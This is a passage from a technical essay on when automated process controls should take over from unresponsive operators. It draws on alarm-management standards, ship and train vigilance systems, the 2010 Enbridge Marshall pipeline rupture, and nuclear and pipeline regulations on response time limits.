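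Finally, an action can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. If the system frees the stuck valve overnight and resumes the delivery, the operator may never learn why the valve stuck, and the fault may return next month. The rule treats each fault as a separate event, so it ignores that later harm. The problem is worse if somebody has tampered with the controls. In *Cyber Incident Strategy for the Process Industry*, a lecture on responding to cyberattacks, Koelemij (2026) advises staff to keep investigating an unexplained fault until they find a credible cause, and to preserve evidence where it is safe to do so. The system should therefore save the recent readings, commands and controller settings somewhere that a restart will not erase before it acts, unless saving them would delay an urgent stop.

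### Stop only, or permit repairs

When nobody answers, some designers would let the system stop the process and do nothing else. A stop is usually a short sequence that engineers can test in advance, whereas a repair depends on a correct diagnosis. The rule-based diagnosis described earlier was correct in 70% of its simulated scenarios, below the 83% threshold for the invented repair.

Trying to recover can also use up the time needed for a safe stop. At a French refinery in January 2003, operators spent an afternoon trying to bring a cracking unit back to normal before shutting it down at 6:30 pm. The unit sent 10 tonnes of catalyst up its stack, and the French Ministry of Ecology concludes that the attempt had lost precious time. In September 2000, a maintenance worker at a chemical plant bypassed the safety devices on a heating circuit to restart production, then left for half an hour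 to help another workshop. The circuit overheated and a joint ruptured. People made both decisions, but engineers could build the same mistakes into software that puts production first.

Restarting the controls can also lead to wrong commands, even when the restored software has no faults. Koelemij points out that control systems often save a snapshot of their state every 30 or 60 minutes, and that the plant may have changed since the last one. If a mixing vessel's controller is restored to an earlier step, it might add an ingredient that is already in the vessel.

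The case for allowing repairs is strongest where a process remains dangerous after it stops. If a reactor still needs cooling after its feed has stopped, restarting a failed cooling pump is part of making it safe. After the 2004 fire, the French plant planned an emergency cooling circuit for this purpose. Repairs may also be justified where a stop would cut off a supply that people depend on, or where no technician could arrive for days.

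A stop-only default is better for the tank, because once the backup valve is shut the fuel stays where it is and the inlet valve can wait for a technician. A reactor that generates its own heat still needs cooling after it stops. The choice therefore depends on what must keep running after the stop. It is reasonable to let the system restore those services by itself, provided that engineers have tested the repair on the same equipment and a safe fallback remains if it fails. Repairs that only restore production should wait for a person's approval. Designers also need to limit the number of attempts, because each failure leaves less time for the fallback to work.

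## Alerting people and establishing that nobody is responding

Before taking the default action its designers chose, the system has to give people a fair chance to act. At the tank, it has 20 minutes to reach someone who can deal with the fault before it closes the backup valve. It also has to handle cases where nobody answers, or where someone answers but the level keeps rising.

### What an alarm has to tell the operator

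A message that needs no action, such as "delivery started", is not an alarm under the definition used by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), so it belongs in a log. *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a paper from the safety consultancy exida, recommends telling the operator the cause of each alarm, the corrective action, the consequence, the time available to respond and any safety implications.

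An alarm that reads "Tank 4 high level" leaves out nearly all of this. A better message at 3:00 am (an invented example) would be "Tank 4 inlet valve has not confirmed closed. Level rising 2 cm a minute, overflow at 3:50. Close the backup valve. It will close automatically at 3:20 unless you veto." It gives the evidence and leaves the diagnosis to the operator, since the fault may be in the valve's position switch. The last sentence is necessary only for a timed takeover. Without it, an operator might start a slower remedy and be surprised when the backup valve closes.

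### How many alarms one person can handle

Even a well-written alarm fails if it arrives among too many others. exida reproduces these limits from the 2009 edition of ISA-18.2, the American standard on alarm management. They apply to each operator's average over at least 30 days.

| Period | Very likely to be acceptable | Maximum manageable |
|---|---|---|
| Day | About 150 alarms | About 300 |
| Hour | About 6 | About 12 |
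| Ten minutes | About 1 | About 2 |

Emerson, which sells control systems, gives a looser example, with a target of fewer than 288 alarms a day and action required above 432. A control room with 280 alarms a day would meet Emerson's target but be just below the ISA maximum, so an owner who is told that a control room is "within guidelines" should ask which guidelines were used.

Because the limits apply to each person rather than each site, they matter most where one operator watches several places. Five terminals that each raise only 60 alarms a day would together send their operator 300. The 2024 edition of EEMUA 191, a widely used industry guide, has new material on alarms at remote sites, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024).

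Average alarm rates also hide bursts. IChemE's example of an alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. ISA-18.2 allows more than ten alarms in fewer than 1% of ten-minute periods, or about ten periods a week.

One of the best-known alarm floods happened at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. After a plant disturbance, the outlet valve stuck closed on a debutaniser, a column that separates out light hydrocarbons. The control system showed the valve as open, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The screens gave no overview of the process, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre records that their layout made it hard for the operators to understand the cause.

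exida reports that 275 alarms reached the operators in the 11 minutes before the explosion. That is one every 2.4 seconds, or about 125 times the maximum manageable rate. exida adds that the operators abandoned the control system before the explosion. They were present and awake, but a timer that counted only responses to alarms could have classed them as absent. The overloaded flare system gave way and released about 20 tonnes of vapour and liquid. Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire* puts the toll at 26 injuries and the cost of rebuilding at some £48 million.

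Timed takeovers are especially dangerous during an alarm flood. If 30 alarms each start a timer, the system might take 30 default actions within a few minutes, while nobody understands the state of the plant. Designers should therefore reserve timers for a few alarms, give those alarms the highest priority and decide in advance which action comes first when several are pending. The system can also count alarms as they arrive to detect a flood. During a flood, an unanswered alarm is more likely to mean that the operator is overloaded, so the system should call a second person at once.

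### Escalation on ships and trains

Ships have a standard escalation chain with published intervals. A bridge watch alarm checks that the officer on watch has not fallen asleep or ill. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, sets out how it should work in *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002). The alarm stays dormant for between 3 and 12 minutes, then goes through the following stages unless the officer presses a reset button:

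| Stage | Shortest setting | Longest setting |
|---|---|---|
| A light flashes on the bridge | 3 min | 12 min |
| An alarm also sounds on the bridge | 3 min 15 s | 12 min 15 s |
| An alarm sounds where the captain or backup officer is | 3 min 30 s | 12 min 30 s |
| An alarm sounds for other crew who can take corrective action | 5 min | 14 min |

On a large ship, the last interval can be up to 3 minutes instead of 90 seconds, to give the captain time to reach the bridge. The system calls more people at each stage, but it never steers or stops the ship.

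One press of the button counts as proof of presence, but it shows only that someone is within reach, not that they are looking at the sea. The IMO's requirements also make it harder for a crew to cheat. The reset has to be in a part of the bridge with a proper lookout, so nobody can press it from a cabin. Holding it down must not prolong the dormant period, so taping the button down doesn't work. The equipment should be tamper-proof, and only the captain should have access to the settings.

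But those settings include "off", so the captain can disable the alarm without tampering. Another setting turned the alarm on only when the ship's automatic steering was in use. Lloyd's Register, which inspects and classifies ships, reports that the IMO later advised crews not to use that setting.

Engine rooms that run unattended at night escalate alarms in a similar way. Alarms ring in the duty engineer's cabin, and if nobody attends to the fault in the engine room within a limited time, the system calls the other engineers. Going to the machinery is better proof that someone is responding than pressing a button by the bed, because a person can silence a bedside buzzer and go back to sleep.

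A train driver's vigilance device prompts the driver at intervals to press a pedal or button, and takes over by applying the brakes if the driver does not. Some versions also count ordinary use of the controls as a response. Older devices that only required the driver to hold a pedal down could be defeated by a heavy bag or the leg of an unconscious driver. Vigilance devices therefore usually require a fresh movement each time, but a drowsy driver can learn to make that movement without thinking.

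These timers check whether a person is alert while nothing is wrong. The timer at the tank starts only after a fault, when the alarm may be the first thing the operator has had to answer for hours. A terminal owner could use the ship's method and have the system ask operators to confirm their presence during quiet periods. The system could then detect an unattended desk before any fault and find a replacement. But every check interrupts the operator, and frequent checks encourage the same automatic pressing.

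### Telling an absent operator from a broken link

When nobody answers an alarm, the system can narrow down the reason by checking each step between the tank and the operator. The terminal can send the control room a short message, called a heartbeat, every few seconds and expect an automatic reply. The control room computer can confirm receiving the alarm, the screen can confirm displaying it, and the software can record whether the operator is using any other display.

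| What the terminal can establish | Likely situation | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| No heartbeat | The link has failed | Call people by another route, such as a mobile network |
| Heartbeat, but no confirmation from the screen | The display has failed | Show the alarm on another screen and sound it in the room |
| Alarm displayed, operator working on something else | The operator is busy | Call a second person |
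| Alarm displayed, no activity on any screen | The operator is absent, asleep or ill | Call the supervisor at once |

These signs can mislead. An operator who is inactive on every screen may be on the phone arranging a repair, and a working display can show wrong information, as at Milford Haven. The system can use the table to decide whom to call and how, but the table does not justify cancelling the takeover.

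If the link has failed, no answer can arrive over it, so the terminal should try the second route rather than wait the full 20 minutes. If that route also fails, the terminal can close the valve early, because a needless closure does little harm. If the default action is riskier, the terminal should use the remaining time to keep trying to reach someone.

The ship standard also treats equipment failure separately. The watch alarm must indicate its own malfunctions and loss of power, and the malfunction indicator runs on a battery-maintained supply. Otherwise, the crew would take a broken alarm's silence as a sign that the officer was alert.

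### Why an acknowledgement should not end the countdown

Pressing the reset on a ship's bridge restarts the watch alarm's dormant period but doesn't permanently switch the alarm off. This works because the timer checks whether a person is responding, and that check can repeat all night. With a tank, however, the takeover has to happen before the overflow. If each acknowledgement restarted the 20-minute timer, an operator who acknowledged at minutes 15 and 34 would delay the takeover until minute 54, four minutes after the tank would overflow without the safety trip.

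Acknowledging an alarm should therefore delay the takeover only for a limited time, up to a fixed latest moment. In a hypothetical rule for the tank, the first acknowledgement silences the alarm, notifies the supervisor that somebody is dealing with the fault, and moves the takeover from minute 20 to minute 25. Further acknowledgements have no effect. The countdown stops early only if the sensors show that the level has stopped rising or the operator explicitly vetoes the takeover.

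Control rooms already use a similar feature, shelving, which exida describes as letting an operator hide an unimportant alarm temporarily, for example for 30 minutes. That would be too long at the tank, because an alarm shelved at minute 15 would return at minute 45, five minutes before the overflow. Designers should either block shelving for alarms that start a takeover or let the takeover timer run while the alarm is hidden.

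### The Enbridge rupture at Marshall

When a pipeline ruptured at Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, people answered the alarms for more than 17 hours without correcting the fault. *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes what happened.

On Sunday 25 July, operators in Edmonton, Canada, were shutting down a 30-inch crude oil pipeline for a planned ten hours. At 5:58 pm the pipe split in a wetland, 0.6 miles downstream of the Marshall pumping station. Three alarms appeared almost at once: an invalid pressure reading, low pressure at the station's inlet and an automatic shutdown of the station. By 6:03 the leak detection software, which compares expected flow with measured flow, had raised its most serious alarm.

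An analyst who looked after that software decided the cause was column separation, a pocket of vapour in a pipe that is not full. It produces some of the same readings as a rupture. The leak alarm cleared within minutes, as such alarms do when the oil stops flowing, and this reassured the operators. The pressure at Marshall stayed at zero. *Control Room and Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition Group Chairman Factual Report* (2012), an earlier NTSB document, records that the operator had acknowledged the first alarms, which removed them from the list of unacknowledged alarms.

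The second shift arrived at about 8 pm. Enbridge did not require a written handover, and the new operator said nobody had told him about the alarms. At 9:25 pm a resident called emergency services about a strong smell of gas or oil. Firefighters searched for a natural gas leak, found none and left.

At 4:04 am the operator restarted the line, and eight minutes later the leak alarm returned. A second analyst also blamed column separation. The operator reported that there was almost no pressure beyond Marshall, but the analyst and a shift lead told him to keep pumping. Around 5:00 the pumps were moving about 396,000 gallons of oil an hour into the line, but the receiving terminal had taken in only 71,062 gallons since the restart. The operator shut the line down at 5:03.

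The shift lead then called the on-call supervisor. The analyst told them that the alarm was false, and the supervisor agreed to another restart. The operator at the receiving terminal later said that he had warned them about a possible leak. The second restart lasted from 7:20 to 7:52 am and had the same result. Before going home, the pipeline operator told a colleague that it looked like a leak and that "something about this feels wrong."

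On the third shift, a new operator found the previous evening's pressure drop in the records. A shift lead asked the regional manager whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager didn't think so, partly because nobody had phoned to report oil, and said he was happy for them to restart the line. At 11:17 am, a gas utility worker called to report oil running into a creek. The control room began closing remote valves within a minute.

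About 843,444 gallons had escaped. The NTSB calculated that operators had pumped 683,436 gallons, or 81% of the total, into the broken pipe during the two restarts. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and by 2012 the clean-up had cost more than $767 million.

The control room escalated the problem from the operator to a shift lead, a supervisor and a regional manager, but most of them relied on the analysts' explanation. Calling more people helps only if at least one of them looks at different evidence. Detectors that share a sensor have the same weakness.

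### How staff got round the ten-minute rule

Enbridge already had a rule meant to prevent this. In March 1991 another of its pipelines had ruptured at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, spilling 1.7 million gallons. Staff in the same control centre attributed the alarms to column separation and instrument error, and kept pumping for more than an hour. Enbridge then required operators to shut down and isolate a line if they could not establish the reason for an abnormality within ten minutes.

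By 2010 the limit appeared in several procedures, and the NTSB's analysis shows how staff missed or bypassed each of them:

- Three or more leak triggers required an immediate shutdown and emergency calls to field staff. The first shift had three: the sudden pressure drop, the station shutdown and the leak alarm. The line was already stopping, so the calls were what mattered, but nobody made them.
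- A suspected column separation that lasted ten minutes required a shutdown and a field check for a leak. At about 4:24 am the operator reported that the ten minutes were up. A shift lead instead used a draft procedure that started the ten minutes only after an estimated time for filling the pipe, which he put at about 20 minutes.
- A difference of more than 10% between the oil pumped in and the oil received required staff to treat the leak as confirmed. They discussed a far larger gap after the first restart, but the analyst explained that the oil was filling the empty pipe.

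One operator told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the ten-minute limit. The NTSB calls this a culture of deviance, in which breaking a rule becomes normal because earlier breaches did no visible harm. The wording of the 1991 rule made this easier because it applied only when operators could not find a reason, and they could always cite column separation.

### A trigger that would have worked

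A timer that triggers a takeover only when nobody responds would not have helped at Marshall, because operators acknowledged the alarms and called the analysts within minutes. The next table compares this kind of timer with triggers based on the pipeline's condition.

| Possible trigger | Evening shutdown | First restart |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acknowledges the alarm | No action | No action |
| The leak alarm stays on for ten minutes | No action, as it cleared after about three | Stops the line at about 4:22 am |
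| Almost no pressure beyond Marshall after ten minutes of pumping | Does not apply, as the pumps were off | Stops the line by about 4:24 am |
| More than 10% of the oil is missing | Hard to judge once flow has stopped | Stops the line if software checks continuously |

The last trigger needs software because Enbridge's operators added up the volumes only every two hours, and the first restart lasted 59 minutes.

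An automatic stop would also have needed a lock to prevent a second restart until someone had inspected the pipe. If the system had stopped and locked the line at 4:24 am, the pumps would have run for 20 minutes instead of 91 minutes across the two restarts. Assuming oil entered at a steady rate, this would have kept about 533,000 gallons out of the broken pipe, or 63% of the whole spill. The reduction might have been larger, because the operator started a bigger pump around the time of the assumed stop.

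The pressure trigger would not have caught the rupture on the first evening. The system could instead have counted the three leak triggers itself, called out field staff and closed the nearest remote valves. It would have needed to keep a record of alarms that had already cleared, because the leak alarm cleared when the flow stopped, while the pipe was still open. A level alarm at the tank can also clear because the sensor has failed. The timer should therefore stop only when there is positive evidence of a correction, such as a closed valve and a steady level.

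Real column separation would trigger needless shutdowns, though probably few on this pipeline. The control centre had attributed only three alarms on it to column separation since July 2009, none of them near Marshall, where the land is fairly flat. Three inspections in a year would have been little work, and the line could safely stand idle, since it had just done so for ten hours. Across Enbridge's system in 2010, the analysts received between 1.6 and 4.2 calls per shift, and operators said that most leak alarms came from column separation or faulty instruments. On a line where column separation happens every day, the same trigger might stop deliveries so often that staff would disable it.

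A veto would also have needed conditions, because staff who believed that the alarm was false would have vetoed the shutdown at 4:24 am, just as they extended the ten minutes. It could require evidence from outside the control room, such as a report from someone at the site. This would sometimes delay an operator who was right, which is acceptable for a pipeline that can tolerate the delay but not for a process that is dangerous to stop.

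## Setting the time limit

So far the tank's 20-minute time limit has been an assumption. To calculate a limit, designers need to know how long the plant can go without intervention and how long people take to respond.

### Process safety time

The definition of process safety time given earlier, from a failure to the harmful event if nothing is done, follows IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate the time by hand with a simple formula:

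process safety time = (reading at the harmful event − reading at the alarm) / rate of change

At the tank, this gives the 50 minutes used so far.

Process safety time runs from the failure in the definition but from the alarm in the formula. If the tank's target level is 20 cm below the alarm (an invented figure), the alarm sounds ten minutes after the valve fails to close, so the process safety time is 60 minutes by the definition and 50 by the formula. The operator can't use the first ten minutes unless something detects the failure before the alarm sounds. The step timer described earlier could do that within 30 seconds.

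The reading at which harm occurs is often uncertain. For example, nobody knows exactly what pressure will burst a vessel. Akintoye and Harrow use the equipment's design limit instead, which errs on the safe side. The rate of change is a bigger problem because the formula treats it as constant. In a horizontal drum, the same inflow raises the level more than twice as fast at 95% of the drum's height as at 50%, so a designer who used the half-height rate would overestimate the time available.

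A dynamic simulation avoids this by recalculating flows, temperatures and pressures from moment to moment. Akintoye and Harrow built one of a column that recovers xylene, a petrochemical, and caused three failures in it:

| Simulated failure | Normal reading | Alarm | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerant valve closes and a compressor's outlet gas heats up | 62°C | 80°C | 120°C |
| Valve at the top of the column shuts and pressure rises | 0.6 bar | 0.9 bar | 5.3 bar |
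| Feed stops, a level sensor fails and the bottom of the column drains | 33% full | 20% full | 5% full |

In all three cases, the time from alarm to limit was well below the 20 to 30 minutes that the EEMUA 191 guide recommends as a minimum for an operator to respond to a safety alarm. Akintoye and Harrow concluded that an operator's response to these alarms could not count as a layer of protection.

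Moving the alarms closer to the normal readings would not necessarily solve this. If the pressure rose steadily, even an alarm set at the normal 0.6 bar would add only about 7% to the time available, and it would ring constantly.

The result also depends on which failure the engineers simulate. In the third case the level sensor failed as well, so the control system opened the drain valve fully. With a working sensor, the control system would presumably have closed that valve and the column would have drained more slowly. Designers need to choose a severe but believable combination of failures, since a milder one makes the time limit too long.

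### How long people need

Akintoye and Harrow divide an operator's response into detecting the problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and acting. The plant then needs time to react. At the tank, a slow but successful response might look like this (all times invented):

| Step | What the operator does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Returns from another task and sees the alarm | 5 |
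| Diagnosing | Compares the level with the flow meter and valve position | 10 |
| Deciding | Phones the supplier about stopping the delivery | 5 |
| Acting | Sends the command and checks that the tank accepted it | 5 |
| Total | | 25 |

The backup valve then takes three minutes to close, whether the operator or the system gave the command.

Noticing can take far longer than everything else. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, allow at least four hours for detection if workers would find the fault only on rounds they make every four hours. (An IPL is an independent protection layer, a safeguard that works even if the others fail.)

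Bridges and colleagues count diagnosis as part of the decision, and they do not let assessors estimate how long the decision takes, because the estimates vary too much. They allow five minutes for a clear alarm in a simple process and ten where the operator has to work out the cause. The ten minutes come from nuclear research published in 1983, which suggested that control room staff had a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis after ten minutes and 99% after 40. They give no credit for a fault that the operator has never met before.

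The time limit should be long enough for nearly all operators to finish, based on timings of complete responses, including some at night. A limit based on the average response would be too short. If half of all operators finish within ten minutes and nearly all within 25, a ten-minute limit would make the system take over from the other half, nearly all of whom would soon have dealt with the fault. Adding up the slowest plausible time for each step would make the limit too long, because few operators are slow at all four.

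### The two bounds

The wait before the automatic action should be at least as long as nearly all operators need to respond. It can be no longer than the process safety time, counted from the alarm limit, minus a margin and the time needed to confirm the fault and carry out the automatic action.

| At the tank (invented figures) | Minutes |
|---|---|
| From alarm limit to overflow | 50 |
| Confirming the fault | −2 |
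| Closing the backup valve | −3 |
| Margin | −5 |
| Longest possible wait | 40 |
| Time operators need | 25 |

The limit should therefore be between 25 and 40 minutes. The 20 minutes assumed until now would cut off some operators who were about to act. This calculation assumes that the wait starts after confirmation. Alerting the operator at the first detection, as suggested earlier, would add two minutes.

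For this tank, a limit near 25 minutes is better than one near 40. The backup valve would then be shut by minute 30, leaving 20 minutes to call a technician if that valve sticks too. A 40-minute limit leaves only the five-minute margin, and the extra 15 minutes help only the few unusually slow operators. A longer wait makes more sense when the default action is expensive or risky. An acknowledgement cannot postpone the takeover past the upper bound.

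The safety trip switch described earlier is 20 cm below the overflow, and the fuel reaches it at minute 40. With a 40-minute wait after two minutes of confirmation, the trip would always act before the takeover. For the takeover to finish before the trip with the same five-minute margin, the wait can be at most 30 minutes.

Bridges and colleagues use a simpler check, that the whole response should normally take no more than half the process safety time. At the tank, confirmation, the operator's response and valve closure take 30 minutes in total. If the clock starts when the valve fails, the process safety time is 60 minutes and the tank just passes. If the clock starts at the alarm, the process safety time is 50 minutes, so the limit is 25 minutes and the tank fails. A reviewer should therefore find out when the clock starts before judging a time limit.

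Slow default actions have to begin during the wait. A robot that needs 22 minutes to travel and do its work must leave by minute 18 of a 40-minute wait. At that point the operators have not yet had their 25 minutes, so the system would have to send the robot while still waiting for an answer.

### When the bounds cross

If the delivery runs at double the flow, the level rises 4 cm a minute and reaches the overflow in 25 minutes. Subtracting the same ten minutes leaves only 15. Some operators would still answer in time, but the designers could not rely on that, so there is little point in waiting.

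The system should then close the backup valve as soon as it confirms the fault, and report what it has done. This moves the arrangement from level 6 to level 7 on the ten-level scale. If acting at once is unacceptable, for example because the default action is dangerous, the owner has to change the plant.

The terminal could limit the flow so that the level rises no faster than about 2.8 cm a minute, which would give operators their 25 minutes with the alarm where it is. It could also lower the alarm, but at double flow the alarm would have to be 1.4 m below the overflow. That is 20 cm below the target level, so the alarm would ring during every normal delivery unless the terminal also filled the tank less. The step timer would warn operators earlier, but at double flow this would add less than five minutes.

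The British nuclear regulator's guide *Early initiation of safety systems* (ONR, 2024) recommends checking whether a small delay could cause a sudden loss of safety, which it calls a cliff edge. A designer who calculated the time limit only for the normal flow would miss the cliff edge at 2.8 cm a minute.

### The one-in-ten credit

Even with enough time, people sometimes fail to respond correctly. Engineers allow for this in layer-of-protection analysis, which multiplies the yearly frequency of an initial failure by the probability that each safeguard fails. In an example from exida, a plant loses its cooling water once every two years, and its operator fails to respond correctly 20% of the time. With the operator and the other safeguards, the plant would have one fire in about 48,000 years. Without the operator, fires would be five times as frequent.

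The usual assumption is that an operator fails one time in ten. For this, exida requires clear indications of the problem, training in the response, more than 20 minutes to carry it out and an operator who is always monitoring the process, with somebody to take over during breaks. If any of these is missing, the operator gets no credit. exida also mentions a company that gives no credit for an alarm with a process safety time under ten minutes.

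Bridges and colleagues accept one in ten as the probability that an operator's response fails, without further calculation, if the operator has at least 15 minutes, has explicit instructions, can respond without help and can see whether the action worked. The response must also be independent of whatever caused the fault. If an operator opened the wrong valve, analysts cannot assume that the same operator will correct it, because the tiredness or misunderstanding that caused the error may persist.

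The attendance condition is the hardest to meet at the tank. Even with a 40-minute wait, a lone operator who leaves the desk at night without a replacement gets no credit under exida's rules, so the automatic action has to provide the protection.

Bridges and colleagues report the best direct evidence for the figure, from drills at three chemical companies. In each drill, a supervisor handed an operator a card describing a critical alarm, then timed the response. The operators passed all 98 tests. Their average times for the various alarms ranged from 2.2 to 7.0 minutes, and they had 10 to 30 minutes available.

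If the tests are independent and the alarms comparable, 98 passes make a true failure rate above about 3% unlikely. Bridges and colleagues suggest doubling the error rate to allow for the stress of a real event, which would give about 6%, still below one in ten. But the companies tested each alarm only 5 to 12 times. Five passes on a single alarm could still occur with a failure rate as high as 45%, so the claim depends on treating all the alarms as one group.

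The drills also did not test detection, since the operator learned of the alarm from the card. The one-in-ten figure is therefore supported for a practised operator who knows that something is wrong. The drills cannot show how often someone alone at 3:00 am would notice the alarm, which is the situation an owner would install a timed takeover for.

exida doubts that even an 80% success rate is realistic. Critical alarms tend to arrive during major upsets, when the operator may be tired, overloaded or poorly trained. It cites a review of 100 large plant accidents in which operator failure was the second most common cause. Like the French accident database, such a review cannot give a failure rate.

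Another way to test the figure is to estimate the failure rate from working conditions. Bridges and colleagues start from a lowest error rate of 0.0008 and multiply it by a factor for how rarely the operator practises:

practice factor = (250 / n)^0.6 + 0.4 × (n / 1000)²

where n is the number of drills and real responses per year. They then multiply by further factors for stress, fatigue, procedures and other conditions. The table applies the method to an operator who practises once a year.

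| Conditions | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| All other factors normal | 2.2% |
| High stress (×2) and slight fatigue (×2) | 8.8% |
| The same, with accurate but badly formatted procedures (×3) | 26% |

With monthly practice, the first figure falls to about 0.5%. But Bridges and colleagues say that procedures in the process industry are normally no more than 75% accurate, and they assign such procedures a factor of 20, which alone raises 2.2% to 44%. They also say that sites very rarely have all factors at the normal value, so by their method many operators would not qualify for the one-in-ten credit.

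The method also adjusts the error rate for the time available. The rate rises tenfold if operators get only about two-thirds of the time they are expected to need, and falls by between half and nine-tenths if they get more than twice that time and over 20 minutes. A wait that is slightly too short can therefore cause operators to take wrong actions as well as fail to act. These multipliers are partly adapted from nuclear work and partly the consultants' own, so they are better for comparing two designs than for predicting a failure rate.

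Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, says that keeping failures below one in ten may require one drill per operator per alarm each year. A hypothetical control room with 12 operators and ten takeover alarms would then need 120 drills a year, or 30 hours at 15 minutes each. That is practical for ten alarms but not for hundreds. exida lists a lower failure rate, one in 100, for responses so well practised that they are automatic, but adds that process plants rarely achieve this.

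### Nuclear rules

Nuclear regulators use a fixed time for a different purpose, which is to set a minimum period during which designers may not rely on a person. ONR expects a safety system to start automatically for any fault that needs a response in less than about 30 minutes. It also expects the plant to be safe for about 30 minutes after that start without human action. The safety system does not have to wait 30 minutes before acting.

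ONR's guide sets out the calculation as a timeline that starts when the system alerts the operator that the safety function is needed. The safety case (the document that justifies the plant's safety) may normally rely on manual action only after 30 minutes, or after the estimated time for detection, diagnosis and planning if that is longer. The time needed to carry out the action is added to this delay. The operator has to finish before the last moment at which the safety system can start and still make the plant safe.

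If this method were applied to the tank, an operator alerted at minute 2 could not be relied on to act before minute 32. With five minutes allowed for the action, the operator would finish by minute 37, ten minutes before the valve must start to close. At double flow, the valve must start to close at minute 22, so the action would have to be automatic.

According to ONR, the 30 minutes were chosen because people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. The figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The risk of early mistakes is also why operators should not be able to switch off a safety system during this period while it is responding correctly, though they may start one early or help one that has failed. A timed takeover gives the operator a veto during this same period,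 which is another reason to keep the takeover separate from the safety trip.

The guide allows exceptions where the task is simple. A crane driver who hears an alarm already has control of the load and only has to stop, so might get credit for a much faster response. A similar but weaker argument applies to the operator of a simple fuel tank, who may be watching other sites and has to diagnose the fault from a distance.

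Other regulators also use 30 minutes, but the details differ. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives, as example minimums, 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions out in the plant. ONR warns that 60 minutes may not be enough, because somebody has to diagnose the fault, send a worker and wait for the worker to arrive. The association of Western European nuclear regulators starts counting its 30 minutes at the event, which may be earlier than the alert. In 2008, when US officials were working on rules for manual actions, a commenter on a draft published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, asked, "Less than 30 minutes from what?"

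The United States considered a general time rule but decided against it. NRC's *Item B-17* records that the agency identified the issue in 1978. To estimate the benefit of a rule, its staff assumed that trained operators fail once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, while automatic controls fail about once in 10,000. The staff called the uncertainties very large. In 2000 the agency closed the issue with no new requirements because better training, simulators and emergency procedures had already dealt with the concern.

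American engineers have an industry standard for the timing of manual actions at nuclear power plants. Its 1984 edition set simple time requirements with conservative margins, according to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate and validate the time needed for each action. A process plant could similarly start with a fixed number in the first design, then replace it with times measured at the site.

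### The pipeline deadline

*Pipeline Safety* (2022), a rule from the US federal pipeline regulator, PHMSA, requires oil and gas pipeline operators to close the valves around a rupture as soon as practicable, and no more than 30 minutes after identifying it. The rule covers most new or entirely replaced pipelines at least 6 inches in diameter. A court later struck it down for gas gathering lines, which carry gas from wells (Alabama Public Service Commission, 2023).

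PHMSA first proposed limits of 10 minutes to identify a rupture and 40 minutes to close the valves. Safety advocates thought 40 minutes was too long, since some companies assumed 15 in their own spill plans. Northern Natural Gas wanted 60 minutes for both steps together and warned that a shorter limit would lead to hasty shutdowns, which could leave homes without heat. Industry groups pointed out that almost 60% of reported ruptures between 2010 and 2019 had taken longer than 40 minutes. But those pipelines often lacked the remote or automatic valves that the rule requires, so their record is weak evidence of what is possible with such valves. PHMSA had seen companies isolate some pipelines in under 10 minutes.

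Two advisory committees supported a 30-minute limit for closing valves on the condition that PHMSA drop the 10-minute limit for identifying a rupture, and PHMSA agreed. As a result, the 30 minutes start only once a company has identified the rupture, and identifying it can take much longer.

The pipeline companies at San Bruno, California, and Marshall could both have met a 30-minute limit if it had been measured from their own confirmation of the rupture. At San Bruno, a gas pipeline ruptured at 6:11 pm on 9 September 2010, and the explosion killed eight people. The company confirmed the rupture at 7:25 and had isolated the pipe by 7:46. The gas had burned for 95 minutes, 21 of them after the confirmation. At Marshall, Enbridge began closing valves within a minute of hearing that there was oil in the creek, but this was more than 17 hours after the rupture.

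The rule does address the earlier delay in other ways, by defining the warning signs of a possible rupture and requiring written procedures for identifying one. A regulator could argue that both companies had enough evidence much sooner. A fixed deadline for identification would not have fully solved the problem either, since Enbridge's staff found ways around their own ten-minute rule. This is another reason for a timed takeover to start its clock from a sensor reading rather than when a person agrees that there is a fault.

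A company can ask PHMSA for permission to keep a valve open after a rupture, for instance where the pipeline is a hospital's only source of gas. It has to ask in advance, show that closing the valve would endanger the public and agree the plan with local emergency services. PHMSA wanted this settled beforehand because negotiating during a rupture could delay the closure. Plants could handle exceptions to a takeover in the same way.

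### Fixed or adaptive limits

A fixed time limit is easy to test, and operators can learn it, but it is correct only for the conditions its designers assumed. An adaptive limit recalculates the remaining time from current readings. At the tank, it would divide the remaining distance by the rate of rise, then subtract the valve's closing time and the margin.

Suppose the flow doubles ten minutes after the level reaches the alarm. The level has risen 20 cm, and the remaining 80 cm will now take 20 minutes, so the tank overflows at minute 30. An adaptive limit would start closing the valve at minute 22. A fixed 25-minute wait, starting after confirmation, would send the command at minute 27, and the valve would finish closing just about when the fuel reached the top. With a fixed 40-minute wait, the fuel would overflow 12 minutes before the system acted.

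An adaptive limit is unreliable when the sensor readings are wrong. If the level gauge sticks, the calculated rate falls to zero and the countdown never ends. A noisy gauge makes the countdown jump, for example from 18 minutes to 31 to 12, so the operator cannot plan around it.

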